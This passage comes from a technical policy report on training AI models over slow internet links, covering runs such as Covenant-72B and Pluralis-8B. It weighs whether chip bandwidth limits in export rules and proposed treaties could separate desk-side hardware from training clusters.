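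DiLoCo also sends all its data in one burst while the chips wait. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) describes a version that synchronizes one part of the model at a time while training continues, and sends the changes as 4-bit numbers. Epoch AI reports that this reduces the required bandwidth a hundredfold compared with ordinary data parallelism.

Later variants change how workers synchronize. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), workers run at their own pace and synchronize through a central program. The paper reports results comparable to ordinary data parallelism for both dense and mixture-of-experts models. In *SPICE* (2026), workers exchange small selections of parameters directly with one another. When communication was tightly limited, sending fewer parameters to more workers produced better models than sending more parameters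 to fewer workers.

### Each copy still needs a fast group

A DiLoCo worker has to hold and train a whole copy of the model. *Expert parallelism at hero scale* (Wojdyla, 2026) describes a common way of training that keeps 16 bytes in memory for every parameter: two for the parameter, two for its gradient, four for a more precise copy of the parameter and eight for the optimizer. The earlier figure of 10 bytes left out the gradient and the precise copy. For a model with 535 billion parameters, that is almost 8 TiB, while one B200 has 185 GiB. At least 44 B200s would have to share each copy of the model, before storing any intermediate results.

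By the same measure, an RTX 5090 can hold the training state for a model with 2 billion parameters, the GPU in a DGX Station about 16 billion, and a 512 GB Mac Studio 32 billion. The largest open models need far more memory. TecnoAndroid's *Kimi K3 da 2.800 miliardi* reports that the Chinese model Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters in total. A single copy of its training state would need about 45 TB, more than the GPU memory of two GB300 racks.

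DiLoCo lets a developer join distant groups of chips over the internet, but each group still has to be a small cluster. The chips that share a copy of the model exchange data at every step, so they need fast links to each other.

INTELLECT-1, which the company Prime Intellect finished in late 2024, has 10 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens. Up to 14 servers took part, each with eight H100s. According to *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026), the servers alternated between computing for about 38 minutes, or 100 steps, and synchronizing for 8.3 minutes, so they spent about 82% of their time computing. The exchange used 8-bit numbers, so each server had to send nearly 19 GB in a ring, which implies a rate of about 300 Mb/s.

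Lidin and colleagues then trained a much larger model, Covenant-72B, on 1.1 trillion tokens with up to 20 contributors at a time. The model has 72 billion parameters in 80 layers with a hidden width of 8,192, nearly the same shape as the 70-billion-parameter example. Contributors could join and leave without permission, and a blockchain system scored and paid them.

Contributors synchronized every 30 steps and compressed each exchange. Each contributor divided its accumulated changes into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sent only the 64 largest in each block. Each number took 2 bits, plus 12 bits for its position, so a block shrank from 131,072 bits to 896, a factor of 146. The contributor kept a record of what it left out and added most of it to the next round, so small changes eventually got through.

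Each round had 20 minutes of computing and an average of 70 seconds of communication, so the chips computed for 94.5% of the time. Lidin and colleagues give a limit of 500 Mb/s for downloads and 110 Mb/s for uploads per "node". If a node is a whole contributor, 70 seconds is too short. Each contributor's compressed changes come to about 2 GB, and everyone downloads everyone else's, about 37 GB in all, which would take ten minutes at 500 Mb/s. If the limit applied to each of a contributor's eight GPUs, the download would take 75 seconds, close to the reported time. Each contributor would then have had about 4 Gb/s, which is fast for a home but slow for a data center. With only 500 Mb/s per contributor, the chips would still have computed for about 62% of the time.

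The 94.5% also does not measure how close the chips came to their peak speed. The batch size and the length of a round imply about 530 trillion operations per second per GPU, only around a quarter of a B200's 16-bit peak. The slow links between contributors cannot explain this shortfall, because the 530 trillion figure covers only the 20 minutes of computing.

On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the model scored 67.1%, compared with 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B from 2023, which trained on almost twice as many tokens. Llama 2 did better on some other tests, including HellaSwag (84.3% to 80.6%). *ImportAI 449* (2026) said that people would have been pleased with the model in 2023 or 2024, but that it was a bit old-fashioned by 2026.

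Each contributor to Covenant-72B needed at least eight B200s, normally a complete data-center server with its own NVLink domain. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) is therefore misleading when it describes the contributors as anonymous people on home internet connections. Covenant-72B is strong evidence that slow links between servers are tolerable, but it provides no evidence that a developer can do without fast links inside each server.

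### Splitting one copy over the internet

Alexander Long of the company Pluralis told Fortune (2025) that most attempts to train AI on a network of scattered computers require each computer to download the entire model, which limits the model's size. Pluralis has tried to remove this requirement by using pipeline parallelism, in which each computer holds only a few layers.

Pipeline traffic is light for a data center but heavy for a home connection. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes Pluralis-8B, a model that represents each token as 5,120 numbers and reads text in sequences of 4,096 tokens. At 32 bits per number, each sequence produces 671 megabits to send to the next computer. Sending them takes more than three seconds at 200 Mb/s, while the computing takes about 0.28 seconds.

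Pluralis changed the model to make this traffic a hundred times smaller. Normally, a layer can change all 5,120 numbers independently. In Pluralis-8B, each layer can only change them by combining about 51 fixed patterns, which are stored on every computer in advance. The sender transmits how much of each pattern to use, about 51 numbers per token, and the receiver reconstructs the full 5,120 exactly. The restriction leaves the model with fewer parameters to train, 8.6 billion instead of about 12 billion.

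Several computers hold copies of each group of layers, and these copies also have to stay similar. Every 20 steps, the computers average a random 5% of their parameters in the background. On average, they exchange 1/400 of the parameters per step, nearly as small a share as in DiLoCo.

Pluralis-8B was trained on 500 billion tokens over 40 days in May and June 2026. Altogether 330 outside computers contributed, about 60 at a time. More than half had an RTX 4090 or RTX 5090, and most of the others had professional workstation cards or the L40S, a data-center card without NVLink. Contributors needed at least 24 GB of GPU memory and a download speed of at least 200 Mb/s, and their median download speed was 703 Mb/s.

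Per unit of theoretical computing speed, the run processed 63% as many tokens as a comparable model on a cluster of H100s. On the contributors' part of the pipeline, the typical computer waited for data about half as long as it computed (0.14 seconds versus 0.28 seconds). Fast cards on slow connections waited up to 1.9 times as long as they computed. These results are much better than calculations for ordinary training over the internet would suggest.

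However, the run relied heavily on Pluralis's own machines. Only they handled the first and last parts of the model, and the machines on those two parts supplied 30% of the run's total computing speed. Each ran at 504 trillion operations per second, the same speed as an RTX PRO 6000. If the four machines Pluralis kept on each of the other five parts were equally fast, Pluralis supplied more than half of the total.

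Avraham and colleagues also report that the model learned almost as well as a centralized version. The centralized version had the same restriction on its layers and the same sparse averaging, so the comparison measures the effects of unreliable computers and connections. It doesn't show how much the restriction and sparse averaging reduce quality.

Compression can also help with other ways of splitting a model. *Mixtures of Subspaces for Bandwidth Efficient Context Parallel Training* (2026) divided long texts among GPUs to train an 800-million-parameter model. Without compression, training over a 300 Mb/s link was more than 20 times slower than over a 100 Gb/s network and would have taken over 150 days. With compression, the model trained over the slow link matched the centralized one after the same number of steps. Pluralis also reports adapting existing open models over links of about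 200 Mb/s, at more than 40 times the speed of uncompressed training. *FoMoE* (2026) addresses the need for full copies of a model by using mixture-of-experts models, whose experts could be placed in different locations.

### Keeping part of the model in ordinary memory

A developer can also fit a larger model on a GPU by offloading, which means moving data to the computer's ordinary memory or disk until the GPU needs it. Covenant-72B's contributors offloaded the optimizer's data during exchanges and the record of unsent changes during computing. Pluralis-8B's contributors kept optimizer data outside the GPU, which helps explain why they needed at least 80 GB of ordinary memory alongside 24 GB on the card.

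In principle, one RTX 5090 could train the 70-billion-parameter example this way, in a computer with about 1.1 TB of memory. For each batch, the card would read the 140 GB of parameters over PCIe 5.0 once in the forward pass and once in the backward pass, and return the gradients while reading. These transfers would take about 4.4 seconds. The card needs about 5 milliseconds to compute each token, so with more than 900 tokens in a batch, it would spend more time computing than transferring parameters. Training from a disk with a tenth of the bandwidth would require batches at least ten times as large.

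A slow link therefore doesn't prevent one card from training a very large model, but the training would take too long to be practical. At 40% of its peak speed, the card would need almost 2,400 years to process 15 trillion tokens. Offloading solves the memory problem, but reducing the computing time requires more chips.

### How close have these runs come to the frontier?

The table lists the main internet runs. The operations for Consilience and Covenant-72B come from the usual estimate of six per parameter and token.

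| Run | Hardware at one time | Connection | Parameters (billions) | Tokens (trillions) | Total operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1, 2024 | Up to 112 H100s | About 300 Mb/s per server (implied) | 10 | 1.0 | 6 × 10²² |
| Consilience, 2025 | – | Internet | 40 | 1.2 | 2.9 × 10²³ |
| Covenant-72B, 2026 | About 160 B200s | 500 Mb/s down, 110 Mb/s up (see above) | 72 | 1.1 | 4.8 × 10²³ |
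| Pluralis-8B, 2026 | About 100 cards | Median 703 Mb/s down | 8.6 | 0.5 | 3.1 × 10²² |

A large training run over slow links doesn't necessarily produce a capable model. Lidin and colleagues tested the first version of Consilience, a run by Nous Research, and measured 24.2% on MMLU, about what a model would get by guessing among four answers. The low score could come from its data or training settings, so it doesn't prove that slow links were the cause.

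Covenant-72B appears to be the largest completed run of this kind as of December 2026. The team behind it left the network in April. BlockEden.xyz reported that others planned a trillion-parameter run for May, but no results seem to have followed.

All four runs are tiny compared with those of leading developers. DeepSeek-V3, finished at about the same time as INTELLECT-1, took roughly 60 times as many operations to train, and Llama 3.1 405B took about 600 times as many. Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest internet runs had used a thousandth of the compute of Grok 4, a leading model of that year. Covenant-72B, finished three months later, falls within the range Epoch AI gave for those runs.

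The gap had grown by late 2026. Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1* reports that the Colossus 2 data center combines 110,000 GB200 and 440,000 GB300 chips. At 40% of their peak speed, these chips could do all the training computation for Covenant-72B in about 14 minutes and for Pluralis-8B in under a minute.

Epoch AI thinks a shortage of chips, not of bandwidth, will keep internet training behind. If INTELLECT-1 had used 4-bit numbers and sent only a quarter of them, the same links could have supported a model eight times as large and a run with 64 times the compute. Larger models also suit slow links better in one respect, because doubling a model's width doubles pipeline traffic but quadruples computation.

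To estimate how many chips such projects could attract, Epoch AI looked at two other networks of volunteers or independent operators:

- Folding@home, in which people lent their computers for research on proteins, reached 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations per second at its peak. In 100 days, that would be enough for a run of about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, on the scale of GPT-4.
- The Bitcoin network uses equipment worth about $30 billion. The same money would pay for a one-gigawatt AI data center, enough for a run of 3 × 10²⁷ operations.

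From these cases, Epoch AI concludes that internet training networks could grow 30 to 3,000 times larger. Combined with longer runs, that would allow 50 to 5,000 times as much compute per model. Compute in the largest internet training runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold a year for leading models. At those rates, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubts that the growth can last that long and does not expect internet training to catch up this decade.

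Judging by the runs in the table, growth in training compute has already slowed. Covenant-72B came about 15 months after INTELLECT-1 and used eight times as much compute. That is roughly fivefold growth a year, no faster than Epoch AI's figure for leading models. Two runs are weak evidence for a trend, but they make it look less likely that training over slow links will catch up with leading models soon.

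*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes community projects from the plans of large companies, which may train across several sites because one site may not have enough electricity. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* outlines a 10-gigawatt run spread over about a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart, though it expects developers to build larger single sites first. These companies can avoid slow links by using equipment such as the new high-capacity products from Cisco and Marvell for connecting distant data centers, described in Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*. Low-communication methods would still help, because a long cable adds a delay that more bandwidth can't remove.

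### Gaming cards in one computer

Cards in one computer have far faster connections than the cards used to train Pluralis-8B. Passing one uncompressed sequence between that model's pipeline stages would take about 1.3 milliseconds over PCIe 5.0 and 2.6 over PCIe 4.0, or about 1% of the time spent computing, so the lack of NVLink would hardly matter for pipeline parallelism.

Results from Pluralis's own machines suggest how efficiently such cards can train when they seldom wait for data. The machines running the first part of the model spent only 6% as long waiting as computing, and reached 39% of their theoretical peak. Those running the last part reached 36%. Both figures are close to the 40% assumed for H100s in the earlier examples, though they are whole-system measurements over a network, not tests of PCIe. The contributors' machines, which waited longer and where Pluralis deliberately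 kept spare capacity, reached only 19–22%.

Tensor parallelism would be much less efficient. In the 70-billion-parameter example, RTX 4090s would take 0.79 ms to compute each token and 0.29 ms to send data over PCIe 4.0, so they would spend at most 73% of the time computing. NVIDIA's standard driver, which sends the data through main memory, would probably lower that share further.

In either case, a few cards are too slow for a large model. Four RTX 5090s have 128 GB of memory in total, enough for a model of about 8 billion parameters without offloading. At 40% of peak, they would need almost three years to do the computing that went into Pluralis-8B. Chutes, another project on the network behind Covenant-72B, announced an 8-billion-parameter run on RTX 5090s in September 2026 and put its cost at $6,500, according to BrandingBuzz.Agency's *Distributed AI Takes Center Stage as Exploit Summit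 Charts Bittensor's Next Chapter* (2026). A cost that low suggests a short run or very cheap computing.

### Reinforcement learning on loosely connected machines

Reinforcement learning suits slow links better than ordinary training does. Most of the work is generating the attempts the model learns from, and machines that generate separate attempts don't need to exchange data with each other.

In April 2025, Prime Intellect began INTELLECT-2 (Clark, 2025, *Import AI 409*), which used this approach on a model with 32 billion parameters. Epoch AI reports that more than 800 machines generated attempts, while a separate group did the training. Generation used four times as much computing as training, partly because the project discarded sets of attempts that had all scored alike and so gave the model nothing to learn from.

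The generating machines send little data. An attempt of 10,000 tokens takes up about 40 KB, which any home connection can send in well under a second. The machines also have to download the updated model, which is about 64 GB at 16 bits per parameter and takes about eight and a half minutes at 1 Gb/s. They can keep generating during the download, because the method still works with attempts from a slightly outdated model, often two to five updates behind.

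Generating text also takes less memory than training. The 32-billion-parameter model needs about 512 GB to train, but only 64 GB plus some working space to run, which fits on one RTX PRO 6000.

This weakens the claim about links, since reinforcement learning is now an important part of building leading models. But the updates still happen on well-connected chips, and INTELLECT-2 started from QwQ-32B, a model someone else had already trained. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2's larger successor, INTELLECT-3, in a centralized setting, though Epoch AI thinks its success prepares the way for larger decentralized runs.

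### Could China stockpile gaming cards?

The policy institute IAPS studied what would happen if Chinese organizations bought as many powerful consumer GPUs as they could and trained large models on them. It simulated purchases through 2035, and assessed the technical obstacles by reviewing research and interviewing experts in distributed computing. It considered three scenarios:

- In the baseline scenario, buyers import cards legally and avoid provoking stricter rules. IAPS considers this likely if controls on Chinese chipmaking mostly succeed and policy on consumer GPUs doesn't change much.
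- In the massive investment scenario, buyers spend heavily and keep broad access to the market. IAPS considers this implausible, because the US government would probably react, and treats it as an upper limit.
- In the improved enforcement scenario, buyers have less access to legal imports and also have to smuggle cards.

A well-funded effort could collect hundreds of thousands or even millions of cards over ten years. Better rules and enforcement could cut that number to roughly a third. The stockpile could be used to replicate GPT-4 quickly and, within five years, to train a model with the compute IAPS expected for GPT-5. It would still fall short of the frontier and provide at most about a fifth of the computing power of China's own AI chips. IAPS therefore thinks the outcome depends mainly on Chinese chip production. If domestic chips are plentiful and have good software, few buyers would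 bother with gaming cards.

The main attraction of high-end consumer cards is their price. According to IAPS, they cost less than a tenth as much as data-center GPUs and offer three to six times as much theoretical performance per dollar. That comparison excludes electricity. At rated power, an RTX 5090 uses about six times as much energy per 16-bit operation as a B300.

IAPS estimates that data-center GPUs would train large models about three times as fast as consumer GPUs in 2025 and five times as fast in 2035. It attributes the difference mainly to computing speed and memory bandwidth. Calculations of communication time mostly support this explanation for a small group of cards. In the 70-billion-parameter example with tensor parallelism, eight RTX 4090s take 7.2 times as long per token as eight H100s. Slower computing causes about 70% of the extra time and slower links about 30%. With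 pipeline parallelism, the RTX 4090s take 6 times as long, and slower links cause almost none of the extra time.

The same arithmetic suggests that the estimate of three is too low. An H100 is three times as fast as an RTX 4090 only if the RTX 4090 adds up its results at 16 bits. A GB300 is about twelve times as fast as an RTX 5090, or six times as fast if the RTX 5090 adds at 16 bits. Both figures already exceed the forecast for 2035.

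For thousands of cards, the explanation holds only if the stockpiler also buys a fast network. Suppose 8,192 RTX 4090s, eight per server, train the same model in 128 groups of 64, with pipeline parallelism inside each group. Each group computes for about 3.3 seconds per step. If each server has a 10 Gb/s connection, summing the gradients takes another 28 seconds, making the links by far the largest cause of delay. At 100 Gb/s, summing them takes 2.8 seconds, much of which can overlap with computing.

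Low-communication training is a cheaper solution. If the groups synchronized only every 500 steps, the exchange would add less than 2% even at 10 Gb/s, though the model would probably need more compute to reach the same quality. The stockpiler could make up for most of the missing bandwidth with extra cards, at least for dense models. Mixture-of-experts models would be harder to train this way, because synchronizing less often doesn't reduce the expert traffic in every layer.

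## Could a rule use link speed to tell small systems from training clusters?

A rule can limit links on each chip, on a product a company sells as a unit, or on the whole cluster a buyer builds. Each choice affects desk-side machines differently.

The 2022 export rule applied its bandwidth limit to each chip. A per-chip limit exempts today's gaming and workstation cards, however many a buyer installs, because they connect only through PCIe. It treats the desk-side DGX Station as data-center hardware because it has a data-center GPU.

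A product limit covers only the data that enters or leaves the product. It would exempt a workstation with fast links between its chips if its connections to other machines were slow. NVIDIA's 2020 DGX Station, with four A100s on NVLink, is the kind of machine it would exempt.

A limit on a cluster's total computing speed exempts a single desk-side machine, however fast its links are, because one machine is too slow to reach the limit. But enforcing it requires finding out what the buyer has connected, which datasheets don't list.

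### What BIS asked for in 2023

In October 2023, in the same document that removed the interconnect test, the Bureau of Industry and Security asked the public for technical ways to keep chips in ECCN 3A090 from working together in large numbers to train large AI models "with capabilities of concern". Products with such a limit could be exempt from 3A090 and from 4A090, the matching entry for computers.

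BIS gave the example of a company selling a set of AI accelerators, CPUs and network cards, with fast links among up to 256 accelerators. The set's connection to the outside would be limited to 1 GB/s for sending data, receiving it or both.

BIS didn't explain why limiting one direction would be enough, but the idea makes sense for training. Copies of a model that share updates have to both send and receive them, so slowing either direction slows the exchange. A limit on outgoing data alone would still let the buyer load models and training data at full speed. Sending answers to users takes little bandwidth, since 1 GB/s carries 250 million tokens per second at about four bytes per token.

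To enforce the limit, each device might identify itself to the others with a cryptographic signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce. A protected part of each device would store the key. The devices could then refuse fast connections to anything outside the set.

BIS asked for designs that would be hard to circumvent. It also asked how long they would take to bring to market, what they would cost, and whether anyone would buy the products, and it invited other hardware-based ideas. Comments were due December 18, 2023.

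BIS's example keeps the internal links at full speed and cuts the external network to almost nothing. NVIDIA had done the opposite with the A800 and H800, slowing the links inside the server and leaving the network between servers unchanged. Each H800 in DeepSeek's cluster had its own 50 GB/s network connection, so 256 of them could send a combined 12,800 GB/s.

### RAND's fixed set

Kulp and colleagues at RAND, a US research organization, took up the request in *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (2024) and called their version a "fixed set". Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a fixed set as a pod of preauthorized chips that exchange data quickly with each other and slowly with everything else.

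In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) explain how the chips in the set could test for changes, such as new firmware or an extra chip in the pod, and stop working if they found any. Each chip would have a root of trust, a protected component that verifies the chip's identity and software.

A fixed set would let a university or hospital buy fast chips with full-speed links for its own use, and the seller would not need a license. The limit would also stay with the chips, so it would work even if nobody knew where they were, which matters because small clusters are hard to find. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that outside observers can detect most data centers with the computing speed of 10,000 H100s or more, if nobody tries to hide them. A system with the speed of 100 H100s, however, fits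 in a 12-meter container and has no noticeable cooling equipment outside.

The drawback is that the set is rigid. Chips in large systems fail regularly, and O'Gara and colleagues list secure replacement of broken parts as an unsolved problem. An owner also couldn't combine two sets for a large non-AI job, such as a climate simulation.

Such a rule would also be difficult to enforce, because no single component can detect the whole cluster. A server's CPU can detect the connections of its own machine, and a network switch can detect the devices plugged into it. Management software covers more of the cluster, but O'Gara and colleagues doubt that a government could rely on it. Data centers also use equipment from different suppliers with different software.

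Chips already have some of the features such a rule would need. According to Ansari, the H100 counts the traffic over its NVLink and PCIe connections, and a license could cap those counts. The chip can also encrypt PCIe traffic, though O'Gara and colleagues expect that NVLink would need its own encryption hardware. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the think tank CNAS, estimated that leading chipmakers would need 18 months to four years to make such security features robust. All of these designs depend on tamper-resistant hardware, and CNAS warns that commercial security features usually aren't built to stop a well-funded attacker who has physical access to the chip.

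By April 2026, the idea had not become a product. Ansari rates bandwidth limits built into chips as speculative, the lowest of four grades, and cluster-size limits imposed from outside the chip as near-term. Ansari also found no analysis of what bandwidth limit would prevent training leading models while still allowing other large-scale computing. BIS gave no calculation for its 1 GB/s figure.

The idea is still common in proposals for international agreements. Five of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include limits on bandwidth or delay. Versions of the trade that BIS offered also still appear. For example, the Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* would allow more exports of chips with built-in features against smuggling or misuse.

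### How later proposals treat desk-side hardware

Proposals for controls built into hardware mostly exclude gaming cards. CNAS would put the controls mainly on data-center chips. It would prefer that chipmakers make their consumer and data-center designs more distinct, so that consumer chips don't need controls. Slow links are one way to distinguish them, and NVIDIA's gaming cards already have slow links.

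In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) discuss a separate processor, sealed in with an AI chip, that could prove what the chip has done or stop it from breaking agreed rules. They think an agreement could probably exempt consumer GPUs, provided governments made reasonable efforts to limit the cards' usefulness for large-scale computing and to stop any one buyer from stockpiling them for clusters.

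They reason that inspectors and intelligence agencies would probably notice a state or large company using gaming cards at scale. Small groups could still get enough cards to run or adapt models. Restricting new cards would do little to prevent this, because nobody could realistically recall the cards already sold.

Aarne and Petrie also suggest a small tax on features such as high-bandwidth networking in consumer chips. The tax would cost most gamers nothing, since a computer with one graphics card doesn't need a fast network. It could raise the price of machines like the Mac Studio, because Apple advertises how well several of them work together.

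The stockpiling condition probably matters more than the link-speed condition. Gaming cards already have slow links, yet IAPS found that a well-funded buyer could collect hundreds of thousands of them and train large models.

Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer GPUs and CPUs out of their analysis, but they acknowledge that training over slow links will make any compute limit harder to maintain, because more of the work can run on these chips.

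### Rules that define a cluster

According to Ansari, a 2023 US executive order required cloud providers to report clusters with more than 10²⁰ operations per second and network links above 100 Gb/s. The government revoked the order in January 2025. The link condition would exclude few systems today, since even the DGX Spark has 200 Gb/s networking. The computing condition excluded most systems, because reaching it takes about 100,000 H100s at 16 bits.

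A much stricter definition appears in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit. It covers any set of AI chips or networked cluster with more computing speed or more accelerator memory than 16 H100s. Chips count as networked if they meet any one of three conditions:

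- They are in the same place.
- The links between their separate machines add up to more than 25 Gb/s, or about 3 GB/s.
- They are networked to work on a job together.

The joining word is "or", so slow links don't exempt a cluster. A room full of unconnected AI chips could count.

The limit of 16 fits the draft's other thresholds. MIRI's *Summary* says the agreement would require monitoring of training runs above 10²² operations and prohibit those above 10²⁴. At 40% of their peak speed, 16 H100s would reach 10²² operations in about 18 days and 10²⁴ in about five years.

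According to the summary, an H100 also has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer computers, so the limit would equal roughly 50 to 160 such computers. The next table gives the smallest number of each desk-side machine compared earlier that would exceed each limit, assuming the agreement treats their processors as AI chips. The memory totals include memory shared by the CPU and GPU, except for the DGX Station, where they include only GPU memory.

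| Machine or card | Number that exceeds the speed limit | Number that exceeds the memory limit |
|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 | 38 | 41 |
| RTX PRO 6000 | 32 | 14 |
| DGX Spark | 127 | 11 |
| DGX Station | 5 | 6 |
| Mac Studio with 512 GB | – | 3 |

No single machine comes close, but the memory limit would have odd results for small groups of machines. Eleven DGX Sparks in one office would form a covered cluster with less computing speed than two H100s. So would the four Mac Studios in Apple's test, if each had 512 GB. *Article II*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about the dangers of superintelligence, avoids this problem by counting only computing speed, but it would not cover slow machines with enough memory for very large models.

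The definition also covers groups of computers that no inspector would recognize as a cluster. About 100 cards trained Pluralis-8B at any one time. Together they had more computing speed than 16 H100s and worked on one job, so they met the definition of a covered cluster. But an inspector visiting any one contributor would have found an ordinary computer on a home connection. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* argues that the agreement does not do enough about distributed training.

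### Would 1 GB/s hold back a training run?

DeepSeek-V3 is a convenient test of BIS's example because its 2,048 GPUs would form exactly eight sets of 256. Suppose each set held a complete copy of the model and could send and receive 1 GB/s in total.

The limit would work against ordinary data parallelism. The model's gradients are 1.34 TB at 16 bits, and in an all-reduce among eight sets, each set sends 1.75 times that, or 2.35 TB. Sending that much takes 39 minutes at 1 GB/s, while DeepSeek's training steps took about 20 seconds each.

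If the sets synchronized only every 500 steps, they would compute for about 2.8 hours between exchanges. The exchanges would add 23% to the training time, or 6% if the sets sent 4-bit numbers. Training in eight separate copies also makes each step somewhat less useful. Epoch AI inferred from experiments with low-communication training that this loss is equivalent to cutting compute by a factor of 1.5. If so, the whole run would take 1.6 to 1.9 times as long. This estimate is rough because nobody has completed a run of this kind near the size of V3, but it suggests that a 1 GB/s limit would slow training for a developer with enough chips, not prevent it.

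The limit would be more effective against other ways of dividing the work. Pipeline parallelism sends little data per token, but all 256 chips in a set would have to share the 1 GB/s. At the speed of DeepSeek's run, about three million tokens per second would cross from one set to the next, which would require 43 GB/s in each direction. Each set would therefore need to hold a whole copy of the model, so the set's memory would limit the model's size.

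That ceiling is high and keeps rising. At 16 bytes per parameter, 256 H800s can hold the training state of a model with about 1.3 trillion parameters, not counting the memory needed for intermediate results. The same number of GB300 chips can hold the state for 4.4 trillion parameters, more than Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion.

A single exempt set is also more powerful than it was in 2023. By DeepSeek's count of GPU-hours, 256 H800s would have needed about 15 months to train V3. At the speed measured on GB200 systems, 256 newer chips would need about half a year, with no data leaving the set. BIS wanted to allow training "at a small or medium scale", but a fixed limit on the number of chips allows larger training runs as chips get faster. Limiting the set's total computing speed instead would solve that problem.

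BIS could also lower the bandwidth limit. A limit on outgoing data could be much lower than 1 GB/s without affecting a company that serves text to users, though it would eventually affect one that serves video. Better compression would recover some of the lost training speed. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) expects modest near-term benefits from fixed sets but doubts their long-term value because distributed training is improving quickly. It recommends them only alongside measures that track or limit total computing over time.

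Supporters of a link limit reasonably reply that leading developers avoid slow links when they can, and that even a 60% increase in training time would put a competitor well behind. This supports using the limit to slow a rival down, but the limit would be weak protection in an agreement meant to prevent dangerous models from being trained at all.

### Ordinary links catch up

Each new version of PCIe doubles the bandwidth of the last, and with the usual 16 lanes (parallel connections), an ordinary slot is approaching the 2022 threshold:

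| PCIe version | Both directions, 16 lanes (GB/s) | Share of the 600 GB/s threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | 128 | 21% |
| 6.0 | 256 | 43% |
| 7.0 | 512 | 85% |
| 8.0 | 1,024 | 171% |

Products adopt new PCIe standards years after publication. NVIDIA's gaming cards got PCIe 5.0 in 2025, about six years after the standard came out, and the PCIe 8.0 standard is not due until 2028. Gaming cards may therefore stay below 600 GB/s into the 2030s. Many server CPUs already exceed 600 GB/s, because they have 128 lanes of PCIe 5.0, which total 1,024 GB/s.

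A government can raise the limit. Aarne and Petrie expect that countries would have to review and renegotiate any technical threshold, and they consider imperfect thresholds workable. But a higher limit exempts older data-center chips. A gaming card with PCIe 8.0 would have 1,024 GB/s of link bandwidth, and an H100 has 1,028 GB/s if NVLink and PCIe both count. A limit that exempted the card but covered the H100 would have to fall within that 4 GB/s gap.

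Adding a condition on computing speed, as the 2022 rule did, would exclude server CPUs and switch chips. It would not separate that future gaming card from an H100 if the card also matched the H100's computing speed, which is likely by then. A limit on the ratio of link speed to computing speed wouldn't need regular increases, but it would already fail, because an RTX 5090 has almost as much link bandwidth relative to its computing speed as a GB300.

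Ordinary hardware can already exceed the much lower limits for products and clusters. A 10-gigabit office network port carries 1.25 GB/s each way, so many workstations have ports too fast to qualify for BIS's example. Three computers with such ports could exceed the 25 Gb/s in the draft agreement, but the agreement wouldn't cover them unless they also had the computing speed or memory of more than 16 H100s.

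### What counts as a link between chips?

A link limit also needs a definition of a chip, and new designs make chips harder to define. Many processors now consist of several pieces of silicon, called chiplets, in one package. NVIDIA's data-center Blackwell GPUs, such as the one in the DGX Station, have two large chiplets joined by a 10 TB/s connection. If each chiplet counted as a chip, that connection alone would exceed any chip-level link limit proposed so far.

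BIS's 2026 definition of interconnect bandwidth solves this problem by excluding connections inside a package. But a maker could then avoid a link limit by putting more silicon into one package. A condition on total computing speed would still cover such a package.

NVIDIA's scale-up domain ends at the rack because its copper cables only work over short distances, but Huawei's optical links extend one domain across many racks, so an official could not tell by looking at the cabinets where one product ends and the next begins. A fixed set of chips avoids this problem if the rule defines the set by the chips' identities.

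Processors that share memory can exchange data by writing to it and reading from it. The 2022 rule would not have counted such an exchange, because it ignored traffic to volatile memory. But if a rule counted all memory traffic, a desk-side machine such as a Mac Studio would seem to have faster links than an H100, because its CPU and GPU share one pool of memory at up to 1,200 GB/s. BIS's 2026 rule at least prevents exporters from leaving out traffic to distant memory altogether.

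Chips can also exchange data through the CPU over PCIe instead of NVLink. O'Gara and colleagues expect this to slow training, and suggest adding delay to PCIe connections as a further deterrent. The added delay would penalize gaming cards and workstations, which have no other link.

A limit on how much data enters or leaves a product avoids most of these definitions, because data moving inside the box doesn't count toward it. This is the best argument for BIS's version over the 2022 chip test.

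### Counting connected chips

As an alternative to the fixed set, O'Gara and colleagues describe a cap on how many other chips each chip could communicate with. Only an authorized body, such as a regulator, could change the cap. Each chip would have a cryptographic identity and check the identity of any other chip before exchanging data with it. The chips would also check the cap periodically and drop connections if it had been lowered.

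Encryption could enforce such a rule. If chips encrypt everything they send, only chips with the right key can use the data, so whoever hands out the keys controls the size of the cluster. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) adds that a security processor that manages the keys would detect how the cluster is arranged.

A cap on connected chips would not become outdated when PCIe gets faster. With a cap of eight, a desk-side workstation could have as many fast links as a current server, and its owner would never notice the limit. A licensed data center could get a higher cap. Replacing a broken chip should also be easier than in a fixed set of chips.

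Any fixed cap would still become more permissive as chips got faster, so it would have to fall over time or be based on computing speed, like the draft agreement's 16 H100s. It would also be less effective against training that synchronizes rarely, because separate clusters could each stay below the cap and exchange updates through ordinary computers every few hours.

The draft treaty on the book's website deals with this by restricting research as well as hardware. Its Article VIII covers work on distributed or decentralized training and on training methods designed for consumer hardware. That would include most research on low-communication training since DiLoCo, including work by companies that only want to connect their own data centers.
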